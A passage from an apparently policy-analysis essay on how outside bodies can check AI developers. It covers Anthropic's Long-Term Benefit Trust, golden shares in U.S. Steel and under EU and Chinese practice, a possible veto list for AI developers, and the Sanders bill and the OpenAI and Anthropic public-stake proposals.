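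The founders would have some financial reason to resist. At $111.50 a share, the price of the first trade after the listing, each founder's remaining stock was worth about $26 billion. According to The Straits Times, they have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, which would leave each of them with about $5 billion. The directors the trust elects can also have a financial stake in Anthropic, though trustees cannot. Hastings holds a small number of shares, and a charitable fund he established considered buying up to $300 million of stock in the offering.

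So the trust would probably succeed in delaying the model's release by a few weeks or months. It would find it much harder to block the release permanently or to stop the company from building more capable models, since the founders would have the time and motive to organize an override. Directors who expected to lose such a fight might not start it. AI Lab Watch's worry about unused powers therefore still applies, although the threat now comes from the founders and employees rather than outside investors.

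There is no public example of the trust removing a director, or of the directors it elected outvoting the founders on a question of safety. The directors and founders may have agreed on every important decision so far, or settled their differences privately, as Ben & Jerry's and Unilever did for years.

### To whom the trustees answer

The public has no part in choosing the trustees and no way to remove them. Each year the trustees decide whether to keep one another. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive on new appointments but need not consult anyone else. If the trustees neglect their duties, the company or its larger stockholders can sue them, but the trust agreement gives no such right to people harmed by Anthropic's models.

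Other self-appointed boards have more outside supervision than Anthropic's trust. A government agency oversees Denmark's industrial foundations, and two attorneys general can examine whether OpenAI's foundation is serving its mission. Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers describe any public official as having a similar role over the trust. Stockholders are the only outsiders with a right to enforce it, and they have a financial reason to complain if trustees are too cautious but much less reason if trustees are too compliant.

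Morley and colleagues compare the trustees to the board of a nonprofit hospital, which also chooses its own successors. But a hospital board normally answers to an attorney general and health regulators, and its decisions mostly affect people nearby. Anthropic created the trust partly because it thought laws had not caught up with AI. The lack of other supervision is a reason to expect more openness from the trustees than from a hospital board.

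Letting trustees choose their successors still has some advantages. If politicians appointed them, each new government could replace them with allies, which Anthropic might fear given its disputes with the federal government in 2026. A public election would be expensive, and few voters would know the candidates. Self-appointment also protects the trustees from investors, which was the main purpose of the trust.

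It offers much less protection from the company itself. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, became a trustee in January 2026 and stepped down later that year to become Anthropic's first Chief Global Affairs Officer. A trustee who owns no stock can still hope for a well-paid job at the company, which might make them less willing to oppose its leaders. There is no evidence that this affected Cuéllar's decisions. A rule that trustees must wait two or three years before working for Anthropic would remove most of this doubt, though it might put off some good candidates.

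In 2024, AI Lab Watch asked Anthropic to announce major changes to the trust promptly, and to either publish the trust agreement or let an independent reader examine it in confidence and report any serious concerns. The trustees could go further and publish a yearly account of how they chose directors, what information the company refused them, and whether they had advised against a release that went ahead. Readers could then judge whether the trustees were using their powers, though they could not dismiss anyone.

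## Government golden shares: U.S. Steel, Europe and China

A golden share can give a government vetoes over a company, and the public can vote that government out, whereas it cannot remove Anthropic's trustees. European governments adopted golden shares in the 1980s to keep a say in the state companies they were selling. Holland & Knight (2025) cites Britain's share in BAE Systems and France's in Thales, both defense companies. Such shares were very rare in the United States until June 2025, when President Trump obtained one in U.S. Steel.

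### What the U.S. Steel share covers

Trump demanded the golden share as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion. It is a single share of preferred stock, called Class G, with no claim on profits. Its powers come partly from a confidential national security agreement and partly from the company's public charter. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* quotes the charter article, which lists ten kinds of decision that require written consent and are void without it.

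| Decision that needs consent | Time limit or exception |
|---|---|
| Changing or waiving any part of the charter | Changes that the security agreement provides for |
| Changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or reincorporating abroad | None |
| Reducing or delaying the promised investment, about $10.8 billion by the end of 2028 | Depends on the company getting its permits quickly |
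| Closing, idling or selling a plant | Ends in June 2027 for Granite City and June 2035 for other plants; temporary idling and emergencies are exempt |
| Rejecting the government's recommendations on trade actions | None |
| Buying a significant US business that competes with the company or its suppliers | None |
| Setting average spot prices below 85% of a market index | Measured over six months |
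| Taking direct financial help from Japan's government | Loans on commercial terms and research aid in Japan are exempt |
| Cutting employees' base pay | Ends in June 2030 |
| Materially changing where the company gets raw materials and steel | Changes intended to benefit the company, its operations or its customers |

The share is perpetual, as Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said, but its protections for plants and pay, which probably matter most to the workers, have end dates. The exception for raw materials is so broad that the company could probably use it to justify almost any change.

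While Trump is president, he or his designee gives the consent. At any other time, the Treasury and Commerce departments do. Techdirt regards this as a politician personally capturing a company. Heifetz, a former national security official, thinks in *The Nippon-U.S. Steel Deal, a Golden Share, and Magic Beans* that the difference is mostly rhetorical, because the departments answer to the president anyway. Heifetz is right about who has the final say, but a department normally has staff who know the company and keep records of what they decide, and a president acting alone may not.

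In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) stated that he held the share himself. He delegated the consent power to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, and appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the board. The companies had called this seat an independent directorship, but Shapiro is independent only of Nippon Steel. The letter cites a newer version of the charter than the one Techdirt quotes, so some of the ten items may have changed since June 2025.

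U.S. Steel cannot remove the share by itself, because any change to the charter needs the government's consent. The government can give that consent, or let a plant close, without asking Congress, so the veto restrains the company only while the administration in office is willing to use it.

### The Granite City plant

The share's first test came within three months. In early September 2025, U.S. Steel told the 800 workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that operations would stop in November, though it planned to keep paying them (Fortune, 2025). Lutnick learned of the plan, and the company dropped it within about two weeks. The White House said Lutnick had told the company that Trump would use the golden share, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant*.

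The company's chief executive, David Burritt, later denied that Trump had vetoed the closure, according to CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*. In June 2026 Lutnick also indicated that the government had not had to use the share, according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*. These accounts are compatible if Lutnick's warning was enough and nobody formally refused consent. Lutnick said the usual method was a short telephone call between Burritt and either himself or the president. This is very fast, but the public gets no reasons to examine, and a count of formal vetoes would miss most of the government's influence.

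The cost of the intervention is hard to estimate. In December 2025 U.S. Steel decided to restart an idle blast furnace at Granite City, which Burritt attributed to higher demand. The government may therefore have prevented a mistaken closure, or the company may have been making the best of a plant it had to keep. The Congressional Research Service's *Nippon Steel's Acquisition of U.S. Steel* (2026) points out that money spent on old plants may not be available for new technology.

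The share has also affected people who were not parties to it. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026) reports that the security agreement complicated contract talks between the steelworkers' union and U.S. Steel, and the union's talks with a competitor, Cleveland-Cliffs.

### The law that gave the government its leverage

The government got the share without paying for it, by threatening to stop the sale under section 721 of the Defense Production Act. That section authorizes the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, to review foreign acquisitions. If CFIUS finds a threat to national security, it can impose conditions or refer the case to the president, who can block the deal.

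CFIUS could not agree on what to do about Nippon Steel's proposed purchase of U.S. Steel, and President Biden blocked it in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review that April. Cooley, Carone and Liu write in *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* that no president had previously reopened a review closed by a predecessor. By then Nippon Steel had spent well over a year on the deal and was ready to concede a lot. Its chairman, Eiji Hashimoto, said the golden share was his company's idea, according to Fortune (2025).

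Courts have little power to limit such bargains. The main precedent is *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), in which a Chinese-owned company challenged an order to give up wind farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. But section 721 forbids courts to review the president's finding that a threat exists. *Tools of Statecraft* (2026), a Harvard Law Review comment, concludes from this that the U.S. Steel share has a solid legal basis.

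That prediction is probably right, but the reasoning is a little uncomfortable. The conditions must address the security threat, and the president decides what the threat is. Heifetz points out that a rule against moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh to another American city does nothing for national security. A court challenge seems unlikely, since Nippon Steel agreed to the terms and would risk its approval by suing.

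It is less clear how the government would enforce the agreement against a company that resisted. The charter makes unauthorized acts void, but a court cannot easily reopen a plant after the workers have left. The government also has little experience with such lawsuits. According to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), the Justice Department sued in February 2026 to make two Chinese companies sell an American business, and described the case as the first of its kind in a federal district court.

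### Whether the same law could reach an AI developer

Section 721 covers only foreign investment, but several AI developers have foreign investors. SoftBank, a Japanese company, was one of the largest investors in OpenAI's 2026 funding round. CFIUS can review any purchase that would give a foreign buyer control of an American business. Since a 2018 reform, it can also review smaller investments in companies that have critical technology or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board seat, access to nonpublic technical information, or a role in important decisions. CFIUS normally cannot review a purely financial stake.

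The government would have much less leverage over SoftBank's investment in OpenAI than it had over Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel. U.S. Steel's stockholders wanted to sell the whole company, and the president could block the sale. If CFIUS demanded a golden share in OpenAI as a condition of approving SoftBank's investment, SoftBank could give up whatever rights had triggered the review, or OpenAI could look for the money elsewhere. If the deal had already closed, an order to sell the shares would mainly hurt SoftBank.

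The conditions are also supposed to address risks that the foreign investment creates. A foreign stake might justify a veto over sending a trained model abroad, but it would be a poor reason for a veto over releasing the model to American customers, who would face the same danger if every investor were American. A president could still claim that the investment contributed to the danger, and courts could not review the finding of a threat. The government would be most likely to get the chance to impose such conditions if a foreign buyer tried to acquire an entire developer, which seems unlikely for companies as large as OpenAI and Anthropic.

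Without a foreign buyer, the government needs another source of leverage. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* discusses the 9.9% stake that the government took in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Intel was in difficulty and depended on federal support, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can raise enormous sums privately. They still need things from the federal government, such as contracts, permits for data centers and permission to sell abroad, and it could ask for a golden share in return. Congress could also require one by statute, though owners might argue that the veto was a taking, meaning that the government had acquired part of their property and owed them compensation.

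A willing company could add a golden share to its charter without a new law, as U.S. Steel did. At Anthropic, the founders have enough votes to approve or defeat such an amendment once the board proposes it, unless other classes of shareholders must also agree. At OpenAI, a golden share that elected a director would almost certainly need the foundation's consent.

### Europe's limits on golden shares

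European courts have been much stricter. The European Union's treaties forbid restrictions on the movement of capital between member states and between member states and other countries. The EU's Court of Justice applies this ban to special state powers over a company that might discourage people from investing in it, even if the powers treat domestic and foreign investors alike. A government can defend such a power on grounds of public security or another important public interest, but not on purely economic grounds, and the power must suit its purpose and go no further than necessary.

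| Case | The state's powers | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal, 2002 | Limits on foreign ownership of privatized companies; ministerial approval for holdings above 10% | Unlawful | The limits discriminated against foreigners, and the aims were economic |
| France, Elf-Aquitaine, 2002 | Ministerial approval for large holdings in an oil company; a veto over sales of important assets | Unlawful | Secure oil supplies were a valid aim, but investors could not tell when the minister would refuse |
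| Belgium, 2002 | Power to oppose certain decisions at two energy companies | Lawful | Narrow grounds, strict deadlines and court review |
| UK, BAA, 2003 | A veto over the sale of major airports; no investor could hold more than 15% of the votes | Unlawful | Britain argued that these were ordinary company rules and offered no public-interest defense |
| Germany, Volkswagen, 2007 | A 20% limit on any holder's votes, an 80% majority for major decisions, and reserved board seats for two governments | Unlawful | The law gave public shareholders more influence than their investment would normally bring |

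The Portuguese, French and Belgian judgments came on the same day, and comparing them shows fairly precisely what the court would allow. Belgium and France both wanted to protect their energy supplies. But the Belgian companies only had to notify the minister of certain plans, such as selling a pipeline network, and could go ahead without permission unless the government objected within a strict time limit. The minister could object only to protect the country's energy policy, and had to give reasons that a court could review.

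The Volkswagen dispute shows how long enforcement can take. The European Commission, which enforces EU law, opened its case in 2003. After losing in 2007, Germany repealed the vote limit and the reserved seats but kept the 80% rule, which let the state of Lower Saxony block major decisions with its holding of about 20%. The Commission sued again, but in 2013 the court sided with Germany because its first judgment had condemned the 80% rule only in combination with the vote limit. A government that buys enough shares can therefore keep considerable power.

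A golden share can also block a deal before a court rules the share unlawful. On June 30, 2010, Portugal's government used its special shares in Portugal Telecom to block the company's sale of its stake in Vivo, a Brazilian mobile operator, to Spain's Telefónica for €7.15 billion. About three-quarters of shareholder votes had favored the sale. The Court of Justice ruled against the special shares eight days later. Portugal Telecom and Telefónica agreed on a price of €7.5 billion before the end of July.

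For a European AI developer such as France's Mistral, this case law would rule out most of the U.S. Steel list. A government could hardly defend a veto over prices, wages or the city where the company has its headquarters. It would have a better case for opposing the transfer of a dangerous model to a hostile buyer, because public security is an accepted ground. The court has mostly dealt with golden shares in energy, telecommunications and transport, so it is uncertain how readily it would accept a risk from AI that had not yet caused harm. A government would have to explain what the danger is and why an ordinary law would not be enough.

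EU law might allow governments more control over military AI, because it lets states protect essential security interests connected with the production of arms. This exception helps to explain how France can keep its golden share in Thales. The EU's restrictions on golden shares no longer bind Britain, which has left the EU. They would also be less of an obstacle to a private body like Anthropic's trust, since they mainly restrict governments.

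The golden share in U.S. Steel would fail the Belgian test on almost every point. The company must get the government's consent in advance, the charter article sets no deadline for an answer, and the government need not give reasons.

### China's special management shares

China's government holds small stakes, which it calls special management shares, in media and internet companies. The best-known is in Beijing ByteDance Technology, a subsidiary of ByteDance, which created TikTok. The subsidiary holds licenses for Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and for the news app Toutiao. ByteDance is also one of China's leading AI developers, so this stake is the closest existing example of a golden share in a leading AI developer.

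In August 2021 Reuters reported, citing company records, that WangTouZhongWen (Beijing) Technology had acquired 1% of the subsidiary that April. Three state bodies own WangTouZhongWen, one of them a fund that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, helped to set up. The stake came with one of three board seats, which went to Wu Shugang, an official with a background at the regulator. A 1% shareholder in an ordinary company could not expect to choose a third of the board.

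The Financial Times has reported that this director has a say in strategy, acquisitions and senior managers' pay, and can choose the person responsible for content. ByteDance is a private company and has not published the full terms. The social network Weibo is listed in New York, so it has had to disclose more about a similar arrangement. A state entity bought 1% of a Weibo subsidiary for about 10.7 million yuan (roughly $1.5 million) and can appoint a director with a veto over certain content decisions and some future fundraising.

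According to Techdirt, TikTok says the stake applies only to the Douyin business, not to the parent company or TikTok abroad. That may accurately describe the legal rights, but it doesn't show how much influence the state has over ByteDance as a whole, because China's government can also withdraw licenses, investigate managers and issue orders. There is no public record of the subsidiary's board votes, so outsiders cannot tell whether Wu has ever blocked anything that officials could not have stopped informally.

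The share may still be useful to the state because a director can ask about a product months before the company announces it, which is when a regulator usually learns of it. At an AI developer, the state could use this early access to influence what a model may discuss before anyone outside the company has seen it.

### Effects on value and investment

Golden shares have been common, but there is little good evidence on how they affect a company's value. Bernardo Bortolotti and Mara Faccio (2009), in *Government Control of Privatized Firms*, studied privatized companies in wealthy countries and found that governments still had voting control of 62.4% of them at the end of 2000, either as the largest shareholder or through special powers. That figure combines two quite different kinds of control. A government that owns 40% of a company can influence almost every decision, so its effect on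 the company may reveal little about the effect of a veto over the sale of a pipeline.

The market's reaction to the U.S. Steel deal is not much more informative. Fortune reported that Nippon Steel's shares fell about 8% in the week the purchase closed. The fall could reflect the golden share, the very high price of the acquisition, the promise to invest about $11 billion more, or a movement in the whole steel industry.

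Heifetz argues that the conditions effectively doubled the price and will make other foreign buyers hesitate. The promised investment was nearly three-quarters of the purchase price, so "doubled" is only a slight exaggeration. But Nippon Steel gets mills and equipment for that money, and it had offered large investments before Trump took office. The real cost of the conditions is the difference between what it will spend and what it would have chosen to spend, which nobody outside the company knows. In Semafor's *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off* (2026), Burritt praised the commitment for giving the company more certainty than it had when it was publicly traded, though he has an obvious reason to flatter an administration that can veto his plans.

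After the veto in the Vivo case, Telefónica raised its offer by 4.9%, which was worth €350 million to Portugal Telecom. Telefónica might have raised it anyway, so the case doesn't show that vetoes make shareholders richer. A company can succeed while a government holds a narrow golden share in it. Britain has one in Rolls-Royce, which makes jet engines and submarine reactors, and the company's stock price rose more than tenfold between October 2022 and October 2025.

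A better study would use the European judgments. When a court unexpectedly strikes down a golden share, an economist can compare the change in the company's stock price over the next few days with the change at similar companies. A larger increase would suggest that investors had seen the golden share as a burden. But this method would mostly measure the value of being open to a takeover, and would provide little evidence of whether the veto delayed decisions or protected anyone else.

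### The R Street Institute's case, and the case for a narrow veto

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, opposes any government stake in an AI developer. It argues that state ownership reliably leads to stagnation and political favoritism, and gives three examples. Germany kept a large stake in Deutsche Telekom after privatizing it, and the company protected its old copper network while other countries moved ahead in broadband. At Airbus, France and Germany fought over whose workers would lose their jobs after delays to the A380 airliner. In 2015 France spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in Renault from 15% to almost 20% and defeat a proposal that would have limited its votes.

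R Street calls the government stakes in Deutsche Telekom, Airbus and Renault "golden shares", but all three are ordinary shareholdings. The difference matters most for Deutsche Telekom. R Street argues that a company with state backing has less reason to take risks, but a government that holds one share with no economic value has no investment to protect. Airbus is also an odd example of failure, as R Street partly concedes, because it became Boeing's equal. France had to buy votes at Renault, which it could not have done through a golden share with a fixed list of vetoes.

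R Street's Granite City example is stronger, because the government did have a golden share there and kept open a plant that the company wanted to close. Its best argument is that people increasingly rely on AI models for information and advice, so a government with power over a developer could influence what the public believes. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government control of AI more generally.

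Limiting the government to a short list of vetoes would not completely remove this danger. A government that could block only mergers could still offer to approve one if the developer made its model more favorable to the president, which would give the government some power over content. Requiring written reasons and court review would make such a bargain riskier, but would not expose one made in a private phone call.

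*Tools of Statecraft* argues for golden shares because they are more flexible than ordinary security agreements, which set fixed rules that a company must follow even when they no longer make sense. With a golden share, the company can explain why a particular closure or sale would do no harm, and the government can decide not to object. This flexibility is an advantage in AI, where a rule about a particular technique or computer may be out of date in a year.

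The comment's further claim, that the share obliges a company to act loyally toward the government as a stockholder, is doubtful. Delaware courts generally treat the special rights of preferred stock as contract terms, so directors must respect the veto but need not otherwise put the government's wishes first. Burritt told CBS News that U.S. Steel has a "fiduciary duty to national security", but Delaware law imposes no such duty on directors.

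A New York Times opinion piece that Fortune quotes proposes a more modest golden share in the largest banks, only to give the public a say in risks it may have to pay for. The reasoning applies fairly well to AI developers, since a catastrophic accident would harm many people who never used the product. But it supports a veto only over decisions that create such risks, not government control over prices, jobs or office locations.

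Foreign customers might still object. The AI researcher Gary Marcus predicted that nobody abroad would trust an American developer partly owned by the US government (Buntz, 2026, *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*). A golden share would probably alarm customers less than a large stake if its whole text were public, but they would assume the worst about a confidential agreement like U.S. Steel's.

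### A possible veto list for an AI developer

The Belgian judgment offers a good model for such a list. A developer would notify a named agency of the listed decisions and could proceed after, say, 21 days unless the agency objected with written reasons. A court could review the objection quickly. Each item would have to be clear enough for the company to know when to notify, and the wait could be no more burdensome than the danger justified.

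| Decision | Is it clear? | Cost of a 21-day wait | Include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A merger or sale of control | Yes, company law already defines these | Small, because such deals take months | Yes |
| Moving the company's incorporation abroad | Yes | Very small | Yes |
| Removing the public benefit or a safety body from the charter | Yes | Very small | Yes |
| Giving a foreign buyer a full copy of a frontier model | Mostly, if the list defines "frontier" | Small for a sale, larger for routine copying to foreign data centers | Yes, with approved locations exempt |
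| Starting a very large training run | Partly | Possibly hundreds of millions of dollars | Only with early notice |
| Releasing a new model | No, without a detailed definition | Large | Probably better in a general law |
| Weakening safety practices | No | Unpredictable | No |

The first three items would have been relevant to real events. xAI gave up its public benefit status without telling the public, and in 2024 OpenAI proposed removing its nonprofit's control. A government with this veto could have objected to either change, and a three-week delay would have made little difference to either business.

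Training runs are harder to control this way. A government can measure a run by the amount of computing it uses, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capability with less, so the threshold would need regular revision. A 21-day wait could also be expensive. A $50 billion computer cluster that lasts five years would lose about $27 million of value a day, or $575 million over the wait. The developer could avoid most of that loss by giving notice during the previous run or using the computers for something else.

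Most people worried about safety would want the list to include a veto over releases, but that is the hardest item to draft. A developer may give a model to its own staff, then to a few customers and finally to everyone, and may update it every few weeks. The list would have to specify which of these steps counts as a release and how large an update must be to count as a new model.

Delay is also a serious objection here. If a developer finishes a major model every 90 days and waits 30 days before each release, its best model is off the market a third of the time. With a 90-day wait, the model on the market would always be one behind its latest. This helps to explain the reaction to Trump's planned executive order on AI in May 2026. Buntz reports that Trump called off the signing after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks objected to its 90-day review. The order he signed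 in June asks developers to voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release.

A release veto in one company's charter would also give its competitors an advantage, whereas a general law could make them all wait. The veto would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, and neither would the OpenAI committee's power to halt releases. To prevent such an attack, the government would need to know what was happening inside the company. A director like Shapiro might help more than any item on the list, if the director understood AI and management had to report safety incidents to the whole board.

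## Government shareholdings: the Sanders plan and OpenAI's 5% offer

A golden share gives a government vetoes but no profits, whereas the American proposals of 2026 mostly concern ordinary shares, with or without votes. By December the federal government had stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count reported by CBS News in *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them, but when TIME asked President Trump in October whether he would add them, he answered "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

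Some of these proposals would give the public power over AI companies, while others would only give it money.

### The Sanders bill

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18, 2026. It would tax any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or large AI models. The company would pay the tax in newly issued stock until the Treasury held 50% of the company.

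To give a government a fraction *g* of a company that has *N* shares, the company must issue

*gN* / (1 − *g*)

new shares. A 5% stake therefore takes one new share for every 19 that exist. A 50% stake takes as many new shares as there are old ones. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to issue 100 more, because 50 more would leave the Treasury with only a third. Every existing owner's percentage falls by half. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% of OpenAI would become 13%, whereas a 5% government stake would reduce it only to 24.7%.

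Sanders describes the tax as one-time, but it would apply again whenever a company issued more stock, including stock for employees. The government's share would stay at 50%, so private owners would bear all the dilution. If a company sold 14% of itself to new investors, as OpenAI agreed to do in March 2026, its earlier private owners would drop from 50% to 36%. This would be a heavy burden for companies that must keep raising money.

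A company that underpaid would owe enough stock to bring the government's holding to 60%, so owners who refused to hand over half the company could lose their majority.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares. The president would appoint its members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to the same party. Members could not own stock in an AI company, and could not work for one until five years after leaving the commission. Anthropic's trustees face no publicly known waiting period of this kind.

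The commission would elect as many directors at each company as its votes allowed. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at stockholders' expense, and nobody could sue them for doing so. This goes much further than the balancing of interests that the law requires of a public benefit corporation. The commission would also have to publish its votes every quarter, which would make its influence more visible to the public than Howard Lutnick's telephone calls with U.S. Steel.

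The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Courts might strike down that protection, because since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to shield officials from dismissal. If they did, the president could control half the votes at most of the country's AI companies.

### Breaking up companies and paying dividends

Companies that mix AI with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them. This would make it possible to gain control of a developer such as Google DeepMind without buying the rest of Alphabet, but 90 days is extremely short for such a split. The terms are also very broad, barring an AI company from sharing a director with any organization that is not an AI company. Read literally, they would force Vas Narasimhan to choose between running Novartis and sitting on Anthropic's board. They would probably also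 end the overlap between the boards of OpenAI and its foundation, which critics would welcome.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion. Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic, then valued at $852 billion and $965 billion, would together have been worth about $900 billion, so most of the fund would have to come from chipmakers, data-center operators and the AI businesses of larger companies.

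Sanders wants to distribute 5% of the fund's value each year, or about $350 billion, a little over $1,000 per American. The source of the cash is unclear. OpenAI and Anthropic lose money, and the bill provides that no distribution shall require a sale of shares. The commission could still choose to sell some. But if it sold 5% of its holdings every year, its stake in a company that issued no new stock would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years, and it would lose much of its voting power. It could instead press the companies to pay dividends, which would leave them less money for research and computers.

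"We're not going to lose any money", Sanders said in AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). The government would not pay for its shares, so it would have no purchase price to lose, but people who had come to rely on $1,000 a year could receive less if AI stocks halved.

Sanders justifies the tax by arguing that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, replies that the funds of Norway and Alaska grew from resources their governments already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). Sanders's argument has some force, but many of the books and articles used in training belong to particular authors, so it supports paying those authors at least as strongly as it supports paying everyone. It also seems a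 better argument for sharing profits than for choosing directors, which needs a separate argument about safety or democracy.

The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee the day Sanders introduced it, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists no later action and no other sponsor. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won control in the November elections, but the bill lapses when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Trump could then veto it.

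### Avi-Yonah and the tax paid in shares

The bill builds on work by two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who proposed that large AI companies pay a tax in stock. Their version would give the public only limited governance powers. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, the tax professor Avi-Yonah calls it a good beginning but doubts that it would raise lasting revenue. AI companies rarely pay dividends, so the government would have to keep selling its shares to get any cash.

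Avi-Yonah thinks the real advantage of the plan is its potential to regulate, and therefore wants to add a golden share, a single share with a list of vetoes. Such a share could give the government control without diluting anyone, and non-voting stock would be enough if the aim were only money. Sanders's 50% stake with full votes makes most sense to people who want both control and money, or who think no list of vetoes could cover everything a developer might do.

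He also sees a political danger: if the government owns part of an AI company, officials may be blamed for failing to prevent a disaster, which could make politicians reluctant to take the stake at all. This is a fair prediction, but the risk of blame could also be an advantage, since it gives officials a reason to watch the company closely.

### OpenAI's offer and the administration's talks

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI produces. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, OpenAI had been talking with White House officials for more than a year about donating 1% to 5% of its equity. The Financial Times reported the 5% figure in July. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* described the talks as very preliminary and reported that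 other AI developers would give similar stakes under the plan.

At the March valuation, 5% of OpenAI was worth about $43 billion, or roughly $125 per American. This would be a one-time gain in wealth, smaller than the yearly payment Sanders promises. The stake also would not come with the board seats that Sanders wants (Chivers, 2026, *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*).

Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favor with the administration. The timing supports this suspicion somewhat, because the White House was then deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had supported some form of public wealth fund before.

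Altman met Sanders soon after the senator announced his plan and agreed in principle with some public ownership, but not with 50%. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* warns that a voluntary scheme could displace a mandatory one. A company that makes a gift can choose the gift's size and terms and ask for something in return, whereas a tax at least treats similar companies alike.

The administration has not settled on a plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to use AI shares to fund "Trump accounts" (investment accounts for American children), while Lutnick prefers a sovereign wealth fund, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration as of July, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

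Anthropic has since proposed its own fund. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge* describes an October 2026 plan to put 5% of the company's shares into a subsidiary that would give money to nonprofits or directly to groups of people. The plan, which needed stockholders' approval, would let the board add 2% each time Anthropic's value rose by half above a baseline. At a value of $2 trillion, the first 5% would be worth $100 billion, but the public would have no say in how Anthropic spent it. Delaware law also generally stops a company from voting its own stock through a subsidiary, so the fund would not change who controls Anthropic.

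| Proposal | Stake | Power for the public | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | 50% of every class of stock | Votes and board seats | In committee; lapses in January |
| Bearer-Friend and Polcz | A fraction, paid as a tax | Limited governance rights | Academic proposal |
| Avi-Yonah | The same, plus a golden share | Government control rights | Academic proposal |
| OpenAI's offer | 1% to 5%, donated | None proposed | No public agreement |
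| Trump administration | Undecided | Undecided | Trump says he "might" |
| Anthropic's fund | 5% at first | None | Announced in October |

### How many votes a stake would carry

Financial Express reports that Anthropic's Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the vote on general matters. If the government owned half of those shares, it would have just under 25% of the vote. It would be the largest Class A shareholder but could still lose every general vote to the founders. It would also have no vote on the four directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses. With 5% of Class A, it would have about 2.5% of the general vote.

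Even a large holding of ordinary OpenAI stock gives its owner no power to elect directors, because the foundation appoints all of them. The government could try to remove some directors, which takes two-thirds of the stockholders' votes. If it held 50% and the foundation held 13%, it would need about 45% of the other investors' votes (16.7 of the remaining 37 percentage points). The foundation would then choose the replacements. A 50% stake would be more useful for blocking decisions. For example, a merger normally needs a majority of the voting stock, so a holder with exactly 50% can stop one.

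The Sanders bill seems designed to avoid this problem. It requires each company to hand over half of every class of stock, regardless of any limit in its charter. Anthropic would have to create a second founders' share and a second trust share for the government. If the two founders' shares split their 50.1% equally, the government would get 25.05% from that class and 24.95% from Class A, for a total of exactly 50%.

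| The government's holding | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the ordinary voting stock | Elects no directors | 2.5% of general votes; elects none of the trust's directors |
| 50% of the ordinary voting stock | Elects no directors, but can block a merger | 25% of general votes; elects none of the trust's directors |
| 50% of every class | Half the votes on all directors | 50% of general votes; half the votes on the trust's directors |

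With exactly half of the general vote, the commission would win nearly every contested election, because some private stockholders always fail to vote. It would probably choose the three Anthropic directors that the trust does not elect. In elections for the other four, the trust and the commission would have one vote each, so neither could win if they disagreed. Under Delaware law, directors normally stay in office until stockholders elect a successor, so the existing four could remain indefinitely. The same deadlock could arise in electing OpenAI's whole board, because the government would have as many of the special Class N shares as the foundation.

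The commission could leave the two bodies that now put a mission above investors unable to act. Congress could avoid this by specifying which directors each side elects. It could also leave the special shares unchanged, in which case the public would own half of each company without controlling either.

### Whether Congress has to approve

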